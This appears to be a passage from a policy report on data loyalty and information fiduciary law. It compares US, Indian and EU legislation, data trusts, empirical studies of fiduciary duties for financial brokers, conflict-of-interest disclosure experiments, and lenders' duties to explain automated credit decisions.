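Grimmelmann's test would give a clear answer in the pancake house example. The company behind a map app would be at fault if it believed that another route was better, but it could properly let the $20 decide between routes it thought equally good. He admits that a court would struggle to establish what a large company believes. But the company's records might help if they showed that its software had ranked another route first before someone adjusted the result.

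Grimmelmann thinks the fiduciary model breaks down where users' interests conflict. YouTube could owe loyalty to the people who make videos, who want to be heard, or to viewers, who may want protection from some of those videos. An attorney avoids this problem by refusing to act for both sides, but eBay has to serve both buyers and sellers. If a platform has to balance its duties to two opposed groups, he says, neither duty is really fiduciary.

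Data loyalty partly escapes this objection because it only forbids a company to benefit unfairly at its users' expense. If eBay hid complaints about sellers because they pay its fees, the duty would apply. If a buyer and a seller disagree about whether a parcel arrived, and eBay gains nothing either way, the duty adds nothing to ordinary sales law. YouTube's decisions about which videos to remove are harder, since it earns money from both video makers and viewers. Richards and colleagues would resolve this by having a company put its most vulnerable users first. But the law would then be taking sides about speech, and a court would be skeptical of that.

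Piety thinks virtually all advertising is manipulative, and she doubts that anyone can separate the manipulative kind from the rest. Advertisers test advertisements and keep only the ones that sell, even if people detest them. She describes Facebook employees using "whales", a casino term for big spenders, for children who ran up large bills in games. That case is easy to condemn under any theory of loyalty, but an advertisement for running shoes is not. H.812 bans all advertising that follows people between companies, so no one has to decide which of it is manipulative, but that question remains for other targeted advertising.

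Piety also argues that fiduciary duties have not restrained companies very well so far. Volkswagen's directors owed duties to their company while its engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. The board of Harvey Weinstein's film company gave him a contract with rising fines for misconduct, apparently expecting him to earn the company more than he cost it. Roth's *The Fiduciary Game* uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to argue that fiduciary duties cannot adequately restrain even traditional fiduciaries.

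Piety's examples concern directors, whose duties are unusually lenient. Courts rarely second-guess their decisions, disclosure excuses most of their conflicts of interest, and insurance often pays if they lose a lawsuit. Legislators could design a duty to users without most of these protections, as Richards and Hartzog try to do in their model statute.

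## Which legislatures have adopted the idea, and in what form?

Legislators have adopted the language of information fiduciaries much more readily than the duty of loyalty. By December 2026, neither Congress nor the legislatures of New York and Vermont had required online companies to be loyal to their users, although lawmakers in those two states had introduced two of the most ambitious bills. India uses the word "fiduciary" in a statute that covers almost every company handling personal data there, but the obligations it attaches to the term are mostly standard data protection rules. The European Union has enacted a duty to act in people's best interests, but only for a small group of intermediaries.

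### The Data Care Act

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, first introduced the Data Care Act in 2018, and it has been reintroduced in every Congress since. In a statement quoted in Civil Beat's *Schatz Reintroduces Bill To Protect Personal Online Data*, he made the same analogy as Balkin, comparing online companies with the doctors and lawyers who already have to handle personal data responsibly.

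The current version of the bill, S.3570, dates from 18 December 2025. An unofficial summary of it by Congress Docket describes the same duties and enforcement as the official text of an earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Data Care Act of 2021* (2021). The bill covers any business that operates across state lines over the internet and collects, even incidentally, data that identifies its users. A bakery that takes orders online and ships cakes to other states would be covered unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, exempted businesses like it.

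The duty of care is narrower here than in ordinary law. It requires a company to keep identifying data reasonably secure and promptly tell users about breaches involving sensitive data, such as health information or passwords. Under the duty of confidentiality, the company may share data only with recipients who accept the same duties by contract, and it must audit those recipients regularly.

The duty of loyalty has a two-part test, and a use of data breaks the duty only if it fails both parts:

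1. The use benefits the company to the detriment of a user.
2. The use either causes foreseeable and material physical or financial harm to a user, or would be "unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable one.

The weather app that sold data about a woman's visits to an addiction clinic would almost certainly fail, because it gained at her expense and most people would be appalled by the sale. The supermarket that charged a regular customer an extra dollar for coffee would probably pass. It gained at her expense too, but $52 a year may not be "material", and a court might find the practice sneaky without finding it "highly offensive". American judges already use nearly the same phrase in lawsuits over invasion of privacy, where the standard is hard to meet.

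The bill deals with data brokers better than Richards and Hartzog's model statute does. A broker that buys records from the app would owe all three duties directly, even if the app ignored the rule on contracts and the broker had signed nothing. A broker that photographed number plates from the roadside would still owe none of them, because its data would not have come from an online service.

Richards and Hartzog object to the second part of the test. In an essay for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they argue that harm belongs to the duty of care, and that disloyalty is a wrong in itself. A lawyer who makes money from a client's business secrets has betrayed the client even if the client loses nothing. The objection is fair, but it applies less to uses that are unexpected and highly offensive, which the test covers even without physical or financial harm. The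 test doesn't protect people like the coffee buyer, whom a company exploits mildly and often.

The FTC would enforce the bill as it enforces its own rules against unfair and deceptive practices, and it would gain power over nonprofits and telephone companies for this purpose. State attorneys general could also sue for their residents, but users could not sue under the bill. For knowing or repeated violations, a court would set the penalty by multiplying the number of days of violation or the number of users harmed, whichever was greater, by an amount up to the FTC's maximum civil penalty, which is more than $50,000. For a company that had harmed 1,000 people, the ceiling would exceed $50 million. Penalties that large would get around the problem that $52 is too little to hire a lawyer over, provided that a regulator took the case. According to another unofficial summary, by Congress.wiki,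 companies could not make users waive the bill's protections by contract.

S.3570 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Schatz introduced it and was still there in the autumn of 2026. It will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Quiver Quantitative's *Data Care Act of 2025* lists 12 co-sponsors, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them. The 2021 version had 17 co-sponsors, none of them Republican.

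### New York's data fiduciary

The New York Privacy Act began in May 2019 as a state senate bill by Kevin Thomas. Hollander, Johnson and Sumner (2019), lawyers at King & Spalding, described its main obligation as a "fiduciary-like duty" in *Broad Consumer Privacy Bill Introduced In New York State Senate*. The duty is stronger than that phrase suggests in a later version, the New York State Assembly's *New York privacy act* (2021), where a section headed "Data fiduciary" requires companies and data brokers to act in the consumer's best interests "without regard to the interests of the entity".

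Taken literally, this is stricter than anything Balkin proposed, because a supermarket that ignored its own interests would sell coffee at cost. A court would presumably avoid that result by relying on the end of the sentence, which requires conduct that a reasonable consumer would expect in the circumstances. The bill also lists "price discrimination" among the privacy risks that companies must guard against, so the coffee buyer would have had a much better case under it than she has under the Data Care Act.

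The same section then repeats the Data Care Act's two-part test. The drafters apparently copied it, since it mentions an "online service provider" and an "end user", terms the New York bill never defines. They didn't explain how this narrow duty fits with the broad one, and a company's lawyers would have argued that the narrow test shows what the broad duty means.

The 2021 text also addressed the conflict with shareholders by providing that the duty to consumers would "supersede any duty owed to owners or shareholders". Khan and Pozen had considered such a change as one way to resolve the conflict. New York would have had trouble applying the clause to the many large companies incorporated in Delaware, and if Tuch is right, the clause was unnecessary.

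Injured consumers could have sued for their actual losses and asked a court to stop the practice. They could not have claimed the company's gains, although that is a standard remedy for breach of fiduciary duty.

Later drafters removed most of this. New York's *Assembly Bill A4947* (2025) has no data fiduciary section. It keeps a "duty of loyalty", but this consists of warning consumers about foreseeable harm before asking for their consent, and avoiding unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The 2021 bill barred a company from using data in a way that benefited it at a consumer's expense and was also unexpected and highly offensive. The 2025 bill instead treats either feature as a reason to write an assessment of the practice. The 2025 bill is much closer to notice and choice, although its consent rules are strict and consumers could still sue.

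Neither version became law. The *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) by O'Donnell Solutions, a New York consultancy, reports that the version numbered S.3044 and A.8158 did not pass both houses in 2026, but that the One Fair Price Act did. The act would stop retailers from using a customer's personal data to set an individual price for her, which is the narrow rule the coffee case seemed to need. However, it exempts common discount programs, so a supermarket might still get much the same result with coupons. The act went to the governor, whose office was expected to discuss changes that industry wanted.

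### A federal title without the duty

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 came closer to passing than any other broad federal privacy bill of recent years. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its first title was headed "Duty of Loyalty".

In their IAPP essay, written while the bill was pending, Richards and Hartzog called the bill a commendable step but counted it among several proposals with "diminished duties of loyalty". The main rule under the heading was data minimization, which allows a company to collect and use only the data that is necessary and proportionate for a permitted purpose. Richards and Hartzog also want such a rule, as one part of loyalty, but it addresses manipulation and betrayals of confidence only indirectly. For instance, a video service needs viewing history to recommend videos. It could collect nothing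 more and still use that history to keep an insomniac watching until four in the morning.

Richards and Hartzog had different complaints about two other bills. Senator Maria Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act had a broader duty of loyalty but, much like the Data Care Act, tied it to harm. The 2022 version of the Kids Online Safety Act required platforms to act in the best interests of minors, which they regard as the defining element of loyalty, but called this a duty of care. Another bill before Congress that year had a title on loyalty that was mostly about data minimization.

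The American Privacy Rights Act, a broad House and Senate proposal of 2024, kept the minimization rule but dropped the loyalty heading. Assembly member Michaelle Solages revived both the earlier federal bill's name and its loyalty heading in a state bill, the New York State Assembly's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2025), which excludes data about employees and job applicants from its definition of protected data. A federal bill of May 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *You Own the Data Act* (2026), is named for the rival idea of data ownership. Ownership can conflict with loyalty because an owner is normally free to sell, while Richards and Hartzog would not let a user's agreement excuse a disloyal use.

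### What Vermont enacted

Vermont's legislature let the data loyalty bill, H.812, die in committee and passed a different privacy law in the same session. The governor signed the new law on 16 June 2026 as Act 145, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026) contains no duty of loyalty and uses the word "loyalty" only in connection with stores' reward schemes.

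Act 145 mostly follows the notice-and-choice approach. A company may collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it chooses and discloses. Consumers can see, correct and delete their data, and can opt out of its sale and of advertising that tracks them across other companies' sites. The law is stricter about sensitive data, which a company may not use or sell without consent, and clicking "agree" on general terms does not count as consent.

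The coffee buyer would gain almost nothing from the act. Its duties do not prevent a company from charging different prices in connection with a genuine loyalty program that the customer has joined voluntarily, and the supermarket's app might well qualify.

The weather app looks like an easier case, because precise location counts as sensitive data, so the app would need the woman's specific consent to sell it. But most of the law applies only to companies that meet certain thresholds, such as handling the sensitive data of 3,000 Vermonters or offering 3,000 Vermonters' data for sale. An app with a million users spread evenly across the United States would have only about 2,000 in Vermont, so it could escape the rule on location data. The act's protections for health data apply to companies of every size, but they cover only data that a company uses to identify someone's health condition.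 A company that only sold its app's location data could argue that it had never used the data that way.

The act also gives people a right to question some automated decisions and, where feasible, to learn the reason for them. But it exempts banks, credit unions and insurance companies, along with data about job applicants, so someone whom a computer turns down for a loan or a job may not be able to use this right. The right is more likely to apply to decisions by landlords and schools.

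Only the Attorney General can enforce Act 145. Legislators wrote in the act that they had decided against letting consumers sue, but might reconsider if the state did not give the Attorney General enough money to enforce it. Until mid-2029, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. H.812 would probably have let people sue, so Vermont gave up private enforcement, among other things, by choosing Act 145 instead.

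### India's data fiduciaries

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the term "data fiduciary" for any person or company that decides why and how to process personal data, the equivalent of a "controller" in European law. The Act calls the individual whose data is processed the "data principal", a term from the law of agency, where an agent acts on a principal's behalf.

In 2018, an Indian committee chaired by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna chose the term "data fiduciary" because it wanted the law to reflect the trust that individuals place in companies. Its draft bill required anyone processing personal data to do so in a "fair and reasonable manner" that respected the person's privacy. The 2023 act kept the term but left out that general duty.

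The act imposes familiar duties on data fiduciaries. They must have consent or rely on a use the act permits, keep data secure, report breaches, and erase data once it has served its purpose. Larger or riskier companies that the government designates must also appoint a data protection officer and undergo audits. For adults, no provision requires a use to be good for the person or forbids the company to profit at her expense. The act comes closer to imposing a duty of loyalty toward children, because companies may not process their data in ways likely to harm their well-being, or aim targeted advertising at them, subject to exemptions.

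Individuals have little power to hold their data fiduciaries to account. A Data Protection Board can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, which go to the government. The act bars civil courts from hearing matters that belong to the Board, and it removes an older provision that let people claim compensation for careless handling of sensitive data. It also places duties on the data principal, who can be fined up to 10,000 rupees for, among other things, filing a frivolous complaint, a rule that would be unusual in trust law.

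The Indian government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and scheduled most of the companies' duties to begin 18 months later, in May 2027. The act also created consent managers, registered companies that let people give, review and withdraw their consents in one place. Under the rules, a consent manager must act "in a fiduciary capacity" toward the individual and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data. This makes it a fiduciary for personal data, unlike the companies the act calls "data fiduciaries."

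### Neutral intermediaries in Europe

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, has a similar effect. It regulates data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that hold data with others who want to use it. For example, a service might let patients choose which researchers see their health records. It could charge for this but could not use the records for its own purposes, and a company with other businesses would have to run the service through a separate legal entity.

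A service that helps individuals exercise their rights must act in their "best interest", which includes advising them before they consent, where appropriate, on how others intend to use their data. The act's preamble describes this as a fiduciary duty. National authorities enforce the rules, and individuals can complain to them.

Balkin would impose a duty of loyalty on companies that make money from data. The European law forbids the intermediary to make money that way, so the duty of loyalty has much less to prevent. This avoids the hardest part of Khan and Pozen's objection, but it leaves out the companies they were worried about. A social network that sells advertising does not count as an intermediary under this law, and other European laws govern it without imposing a duty of loyalty.

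The rule against profiting from data also makes it hard to build a business. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shortened set of intermediary rules into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and a company could keep the service functionally separate from its other businesses without setting up a new legal entity. A voluntary scheme has the same weakness as Balkin and Zittrain's grand bargain, since the companies with the most to lose from being loyal can stay out.

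### The texts compared

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who owes the duty | Test | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act (S.3570) | In a Senate committee | Online services that collect identifying data, and recipients of that data | Gain at the user's expense, plus either material physical or financial harm or a use that is unexpected and highly offensive | FTC and states |
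| New York Privacy Act, 2021 text | Not enacted | Companies and brokers that collect, sell or license personal data | The consumer's best interests, without regard to the company's own | Attorney general and injured consumers |
| New York Privacy Act, 2025 text (A4947) | Not enacted | Companies above certain sizes that decide how to use data | Warn of foreseeable harm; no unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | Attorney general and injured consumers |
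| ADPPA (2022) | Expired | Most companies and nonprofits | Mainly, use only necessary and proportionate data | FTC and states; individuals, for some provisions, after two years |
| Vermont Act 145 | Enacted; in force from January 2028 | Nobody owes a duty of loyalty | None | Attorney General only |
| India's 2023 act | Enacted; most duties scheduled for May 2027 | Any "data fiduciary" | Consent or a permitted use, security and deletion | Data Protection Board |
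| EU Data Governance Act | In force; repeal proposed | Data intermediaries | Best interest of individuals when helping them exercise their rights | National authorities |

New York's 2021 bill, which had the strictest wording, never became law, and the broad laws that did pass contain no general duty of loyalty. Congress has passed none of the broad privacy bills of recent years, including those that did not mention loyalty, so the American part of this record is weaker evidence than it appears that legislators will accept the idea only if it is stripped of its substance.

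### Data trusts

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed in 2019 that the duty of loyalty should fall on someone other than the company that wants the data. In their version of a data trust, people pool their legal rights over their data, such as the rights to see it, delete it or object to its use. An independent trustee exercises those rights on their behalf and owes them the undivided loyalty that trust law requires.

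If 300,000 of the weather app's users belonged to such a trust, the trustee could tell the app that all of them would object at once unless it stopped selling their locations. The same threat from one user would have no effect. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted people to be able to move between many trusts with different policies. One might share health data generously with researchers, while another refused nearly everyone. The trustee would have to read the terms and keep track of what companies do, which individuals can't realistically manage.

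The proposal has problems of its own. A trust needs something for the trustee to hold, and lawyers disagree about whether rights over data can serve this purpose as money or land does in an ordinary trust. Members also need rights worth pooling, which many Americans, unlike Europeans, lack. Somebody must pay the trustee, and a trustee who depended on fees from companies that use the data would have a reason to approve their requests. People would also have to choose a trust, and those who click "agree" without reading may not do so.

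The best-known attempt at a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, though its proposal was not really a trust. The company planned a district with many sensors on Toronto's waterfront, and in 2018 it proposed a "civic data trust" to control the data the sensors collected. Critics asked who the beneficiaries were and why the developer was designing its own overseer. The company abandoned the whole project in 2020.

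In Britain, the Open Data Institute, a nonprofit, ran three pilots in 2018 and 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. Its legal advisers concluded that trust law did not suit the pilots and that contracts or a company would work better. The pilots were mainly about organizations sharing data with each other, so they provide little evidence about Delacroix and Lawrence's plan.

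Lawrence and Delacroix later helped lead the Data Trusts Initiative, which funded three pilots closer to what they had in mind. One was for residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and another was for families in a Scottish study of children's health. The third concerned patients' records at family doctors' practices, after more than a million people in England opted out of sharing theirs in 2021. Most of those patients could express distrust of the terms only by refusing, whereas a trustee might have bargained for better ones. The pilots consulted people and developed designs, but none grew into a large trust that negotiates with technology companies.

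## Do fiduciary duties change how firms with conflicts behave?

No legislature has imposed a general duty of data loyalty, so nobody can yet measure how one affects companies. The nearest evidence comes from financial advice, where American law holds some sellers to a fiduciary duty and others, sometimes only a few miles away, to a lower standard. Tuch, who relied on the comparison with finance, conceded that fiduciary duties had left financial firms' business models largely intact.

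Two kinds of professional sell investment advice in the United States. Investment advisers usually charge a fee, often a percentage of the client's savings, and federal law treats them as fiduciaries. Broker-dealers, or brokers, usually earn a commission on each sale. For decades they only had to recommend something "suitable", so a broker with two suitable products could offer the one that paid him more. Customers struggle to tell the two apart, partly because brokers also call themselves financial advisors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*.

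State courts complicate this, because some hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under judge-made law. The Congressional Research Service says courts in California, Missouri, South Carolina and South Dakota have done so unambiguously.

### Brokers on either side of a state border

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences between states to isolate the effect of the duty. They had records of individual sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurance company now in return for an income later. They compared sales close to either side of state borders, where the law changes but savers are much alike, because whole states differ in many ways besides how their courts view brokers. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty on both sides, so comparing their sales helps show whether something other than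 the law also differs.

Where brokers owed the duty, their customers' annuities earned about 0.25 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk. On savings of $100,000 that is $250 in the first year, and nearly $13,000 after 20 years if the money would otherwise have grown at 5% a year. The duty also shifted sales from variable annuities, whose value depends on a set of investment funds and which often carry high charges, toward fixed indexed annuities, whose returns follow a stock index within limits.

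The duty reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, so opponents of fiduciary rules were partly right to warn that such rules would drive brokers away. But most brokers stayed in business under the stricter law, and their customers did better.

The better returns have two possible explanations, with different consequences for policy. A fiduciary duty brings fixed costs, such as training, records and legal advice, which could keep some firms out of the market. Average returns might then improve because the remaining firms were better, without any firm changing its advice. Alternatively, the duty could lead the same firm to recommend better products, because a client who gets bad advice can sue. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found both. In their simulations, each stricter version of the duty improved the quality of advice, but nobody has observed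 those versions in practice, so this result depends on the model.

A border comparison can't rule out the effects of every other difference between neighboring states, and outside checks are limited because the sales records are confidential. *Econometrica*, which published the study, got temporary access to some of the restricted data and checked the results using a simplified version of the code. Even so, the study is the best available evidence that a fiduciary duty changes what conflicted firms do, and the change it found was modest but worthwhile.

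### A rule that changed sales before it took full effect

In April 2016 the US Labor Department used its authority under ERISA, the 1974 statute on private pension plans, to adopt a rule that made brokers fiduciaries when they advised people about retirement savings. By then, fewer workers had traditional pensions and more had to choose their own investments.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling an expensive annuity than a cheap one, although the buyer would usually prefer the cheap one. They estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed its fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Brokers' sales became more sensitive to buyers' costs, and insurers offered relatively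 more low-expense products. The rule did not require insurers to care about savers, but they responded because brokers had less use for expensive products.

The 52% fall came from a rule that hardly took effect. The government repeatedly delayed the main provisions, and a court threw out the whole rule in 2018. Firms were preparing for a law they expected. One reason to take it seriously was that brokers who wanted to keep earning commissions on many retirement accounts would have had to sign a contract promising to act in the client's best interest, and clients could have sued brokers who broke it.

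This evidence mainly compares sales before and after, so it is weaker than a comparison across a border. Other things were also pushing down costs at the time. A study by the research firm Morningstar, reported in InvestmentNews' *Morningstar*, found that less money went into mutual funds with unusually high sales commissions after the proposal. But Morningstar's Aron Szapiro said the rule sped up trends that were already under way, including a shift toward cheaper funds since the financial crisis and brokers becoming fee-charging advisers.

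According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of brokerage firms registered with the federal securities regulator fell from more than 6,000 to fewer than 4,000 between 2005 and 2018, while the number of registered investment advisers rose from about 9,000 to more than 13,000. Someone looking only at these national totals could mistakenly blame a fiduciary rule for the drop in brokerage firms, which began long before the rule.

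### How the courts ended both Labor Department rules

Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sued over the 2016 rule, and in March 2018 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. The court held that the Labor Department had exceeded its authority under ERISA. It read the statute's word "fiduciary" in its traditional sense, which requires a relationship of trust and confidence, and thought that a salesperson making a pitch usually lacks one. The UK Supreme Court reasoned much the same way about car dealers in *Hopcraft*.

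The Labor Department tried again in April 2024 with a narrower rule. It mainly concerned people who leave a job and move their savings out of the employer's plan, often on a broker's recommendation. This may be the largest financial decision of a person's life, but it usually happens once. Under a test the department adopted in 1975, an adviser is a fiduciary only if the advice is given regularly and four other conditions are met. The 2024 rule would have covered one-time advice as well, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) explains.

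Two federal courts in Texas froze the rule in July 2024, before it took effect. By 2026 the government no longer defended it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) vacated the rule on 12 March, on an unopposed motion, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) did the same five days later. The next day the US Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans to write a replacement. Its official in charge of pensions said the rule had wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of "trust and confidence" with the customer.

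The Labor Department twice tried to extend existing fiduciary law to people whose job is giving retirement advice, and failed. This suggests that regulators or judges would struggle to extend it to technology companies. The failures are weaker evidence against Richards and Hartzog's approach, because a new statute can define who owes the duty instead of relying on an old meaning of "fiduciary".

### Regulation Best Interest

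While the Labor Department was losing in court, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote its own standard for brokers, Regulation Best Interest. The SEC adopted the rule in June 2019, and brokers have had to comply since 30 June 2020. When brokers make a recommendation to an ordinary customer, they must act in the customer's best interest and not put their own interest "ahead of" the customer's.

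The SEC chose its words deliberately. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress had let it impose a duty to act "without regard to" the broker's interest, and the Labor Department had used similar wording. The SEC left those words out, as *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the brokers' trade association SIFMA, points out. The phrase is hard to take literally, since a broker who lives on commissions can't easily disregard them. New York's 2021 privacy bill used nearly the same phrase.

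According to *Regulatory Notice 23-20* from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, brokers can satisfy the rule only by meeting four narrower obligations, which concern disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and internal compliance. The general duty therefore adds no requirement of its own, unlike the one in Richards and Hartzog's statute.

Brokers also owe much less under the rule than investment advisers do. It applies when a broker makes a recommendation, but it doesn't generally require the broker to monitor the account afterwards, and customers can't sue under it. It also doesn't cover trades that customers decide on themselves, according to a summary by IRI (2022), a trade group for the retirement-income industry.

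Supporters say that the rule improves on suitability while preserving commission-based brokers, who suit people with too little money to interest a fee-charging adviser. Critics call it suitability under another name. The evidence so far weakly favors the critics. State regulators examined 443 firms and found that their offerings of "complex, costly and risky products" had grown by 11% after the rule took effect, and that 65% of the firms did not discuss cheaper or less risky products when recommending these, as InvestmentNews' *State regulators* (2021) reported. But the rule applied nationwide, so the regulators had no exempt firms for comparison, and the 11% figure measures what firms offered rather than what they sold.

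Regulators are still enforcing Reg BI. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*, a guide to what its examiners find, lists failures such as recommending risky products that don't fit the customer's circumstances and checking a product only by asking the company that issued it. One critic quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC's Reg BI at year 5* (2025) wants customers to be able to sue, so that enforcement doesn't depend on how many cases regulators have time for. Until then, he says, the rule feels more like a "disclosure upgrade" than a fiduciary standard.

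### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes it. Disclosure is cheap, it leaves both sides free to do business, and it seems obvious that people will correct for a bias they know about.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Some volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Other volunteers advised them, suggesting a figure after examining the jar closely. In one version, the advisers were also paid for the accuracy of the guess. In the other two, the advisers earned more the higher the guess was, and the guessers were told this in only one of them.

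Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict marked the advice down further, but by less than the extra $4 that the advisers had added. Guessers earned less, and advisers more, when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden.

Cain and colleagues offered two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the figure may inflate it to compensate, and an adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate because the listener was warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both mechanisms further and found that showing the listener biased and unbiased advice side by side was a remedy. That is hard to arrange outside a laboratory,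 because people with a conflicted adviser seldom get a second opinion. Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse, since a customer who turns it down after hearing about the commission seems to be accusing the adviser of being swayed by the commission.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In a 2013 experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, disclosure made little difference to how truthful advisers were or how much listeners trusted them. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They found that compulsory disclosure could still make the problem worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the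 bad effects. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor biased by a drug company's payments usually believes her own advice, so her patient has no lie to detect. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the point about doctors is a good one.

So disclosure does not reliably make advice worse. Studies have more consistently found that people who learn of a conflict correct for it too little, or hardly at all, which is reason enough not to rely on disclosure alone.

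### What carries over to data

The annuity studies could measure the effect of a duty of loyalty because an annuity has a return and a price. An economist or a customer's lawyer can say that the customer lost 0.25 points a year. Nobody can produce a similar figure for the woman whose weather app sold records of her clinic visits, or for someone who lost an hour's sleep to a video feed. This makes the effect of a data duty hard to study, and it also weakens the duty. In the border states the duty came from judge-made law, which clients could enforce by suing over measurable losses. Fear of such lawsuits was presumably a large part of why brokers gave better advice. A data duty that only an attorney general could enforce, over harms that nobody can measure in money, looks more like Regulation Best Interest than like the duty that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied.

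Awarding users the company's gains, as Richards and Hartzog's model statute would, solves part of this problem.

The second difference is that a broker who gives up commissions can charge the client a fee, while a free app has no customer fee to rely on. The broker's client was already paying for the advice through the annuity's expenses, and in the 2016 episode insurers also had cheaper products to sell instead. A free app could charge a subscription or show advertisements that match the page and not the person, but either would probably earn less. Meta's recovery after Apple restricted tracking suggests that a very large company can adapt. A small app that depends on selling data might close, so the loss of firms could well exceed the 16% seen among brokers. The closure of a business that sold people's locations without their knowledge would count as a success. But loyalty also has fixed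 costs, such as writing assessments and checking contracts, which would burden honest small firms too.

Regulation Best Interest exempts trades that customers choose themselves. If lawmakers copied that exception for data, a company could describe nearly all of its users' behavior as self-directed. Brokers make recommendations at identifiable moments, but a social network arranges everything its users see before they click. A duty of data loyalty avoids this problem by covering the design of the service, though no study of financial advice tested a duty that broad.

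Even if a state enacted a duty of data loyalty, economists could not easily repeat the border study, because annuity brokers sell locally but an app usually runs the same software everywhere. If a company changed its app nationwide to comply with one state's law, users on both sides of the border would get the same treatment, and the comparison would show no effect even though the law had worked. Researchers could still measure particular practices before and after the law, such as how many apps send locations to data brokers or how long apps keep location data. This would test the specific duties, such as the limits on collection and sharing, but would not reveal much about the general duty of loyalty.

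The disclosure experiments carry over more directly, because notice and choice is a policy of disclosure. The guessers in the coin experiments knew which way the advisers' pay biased the advice and only had to subtract some dollars, but they subtracted too few. Someone who reads that an app "may share information with partners" knows less and has no figure to correct. Reputation might discipline advisers in a competitive market, but it works poorly here because a tenant rejected by a landlord may never learn that data from a weather app contributed to the decision, whereas a guesser can eventually count the coins.

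The finding that advisers exaggerate more is less certain to apply to privacy policies, because the people who write them don't deal with customers face to face. It fits better where a company gives advice and profits from one answer, as when a restaurant pays a map app for a route. There, a "sponsored" label might be a poor substitute for banning the payment, because drivers may not discount the suggested route enough and the company may feel freer to sell routes.

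## How can a firm slant the explanation of an automated decision?

A lender that refuses someone a loan usually has to tell her why, and she may well act on the answer. She might pay off a card, stay in a job she wanted to leave, or come back for a more expensive loan. The lender earns more from some of these choices than from others. Employers and insurers also have an interest in which reasons they give, if only because some are more likely to provoke a lawsuit.

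Automated decisions, which a computer model makes wholly or largely by itself, make this worse. A loan officer may have had one reason in mind, but a model may weigh hundreds of facts about the applicant, so whoever writes the letter can choose among many true reasons for the rejection.

### What firms must tell people

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to explain adverse decisions. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons, and hoped the reasons would inform applicants. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the customer how to get them. The lender cannot give failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason.

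The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator in charge of these notices. Under its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

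In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how this works for computer models, along with 65 other documents. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a model so opaque that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) addressed lenders that tick reasons on a sample form even when those are not the real ones. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents. The circulars mostly restated the statute, the regulation and the commentary, and all three still require lenders to give specific reasons.

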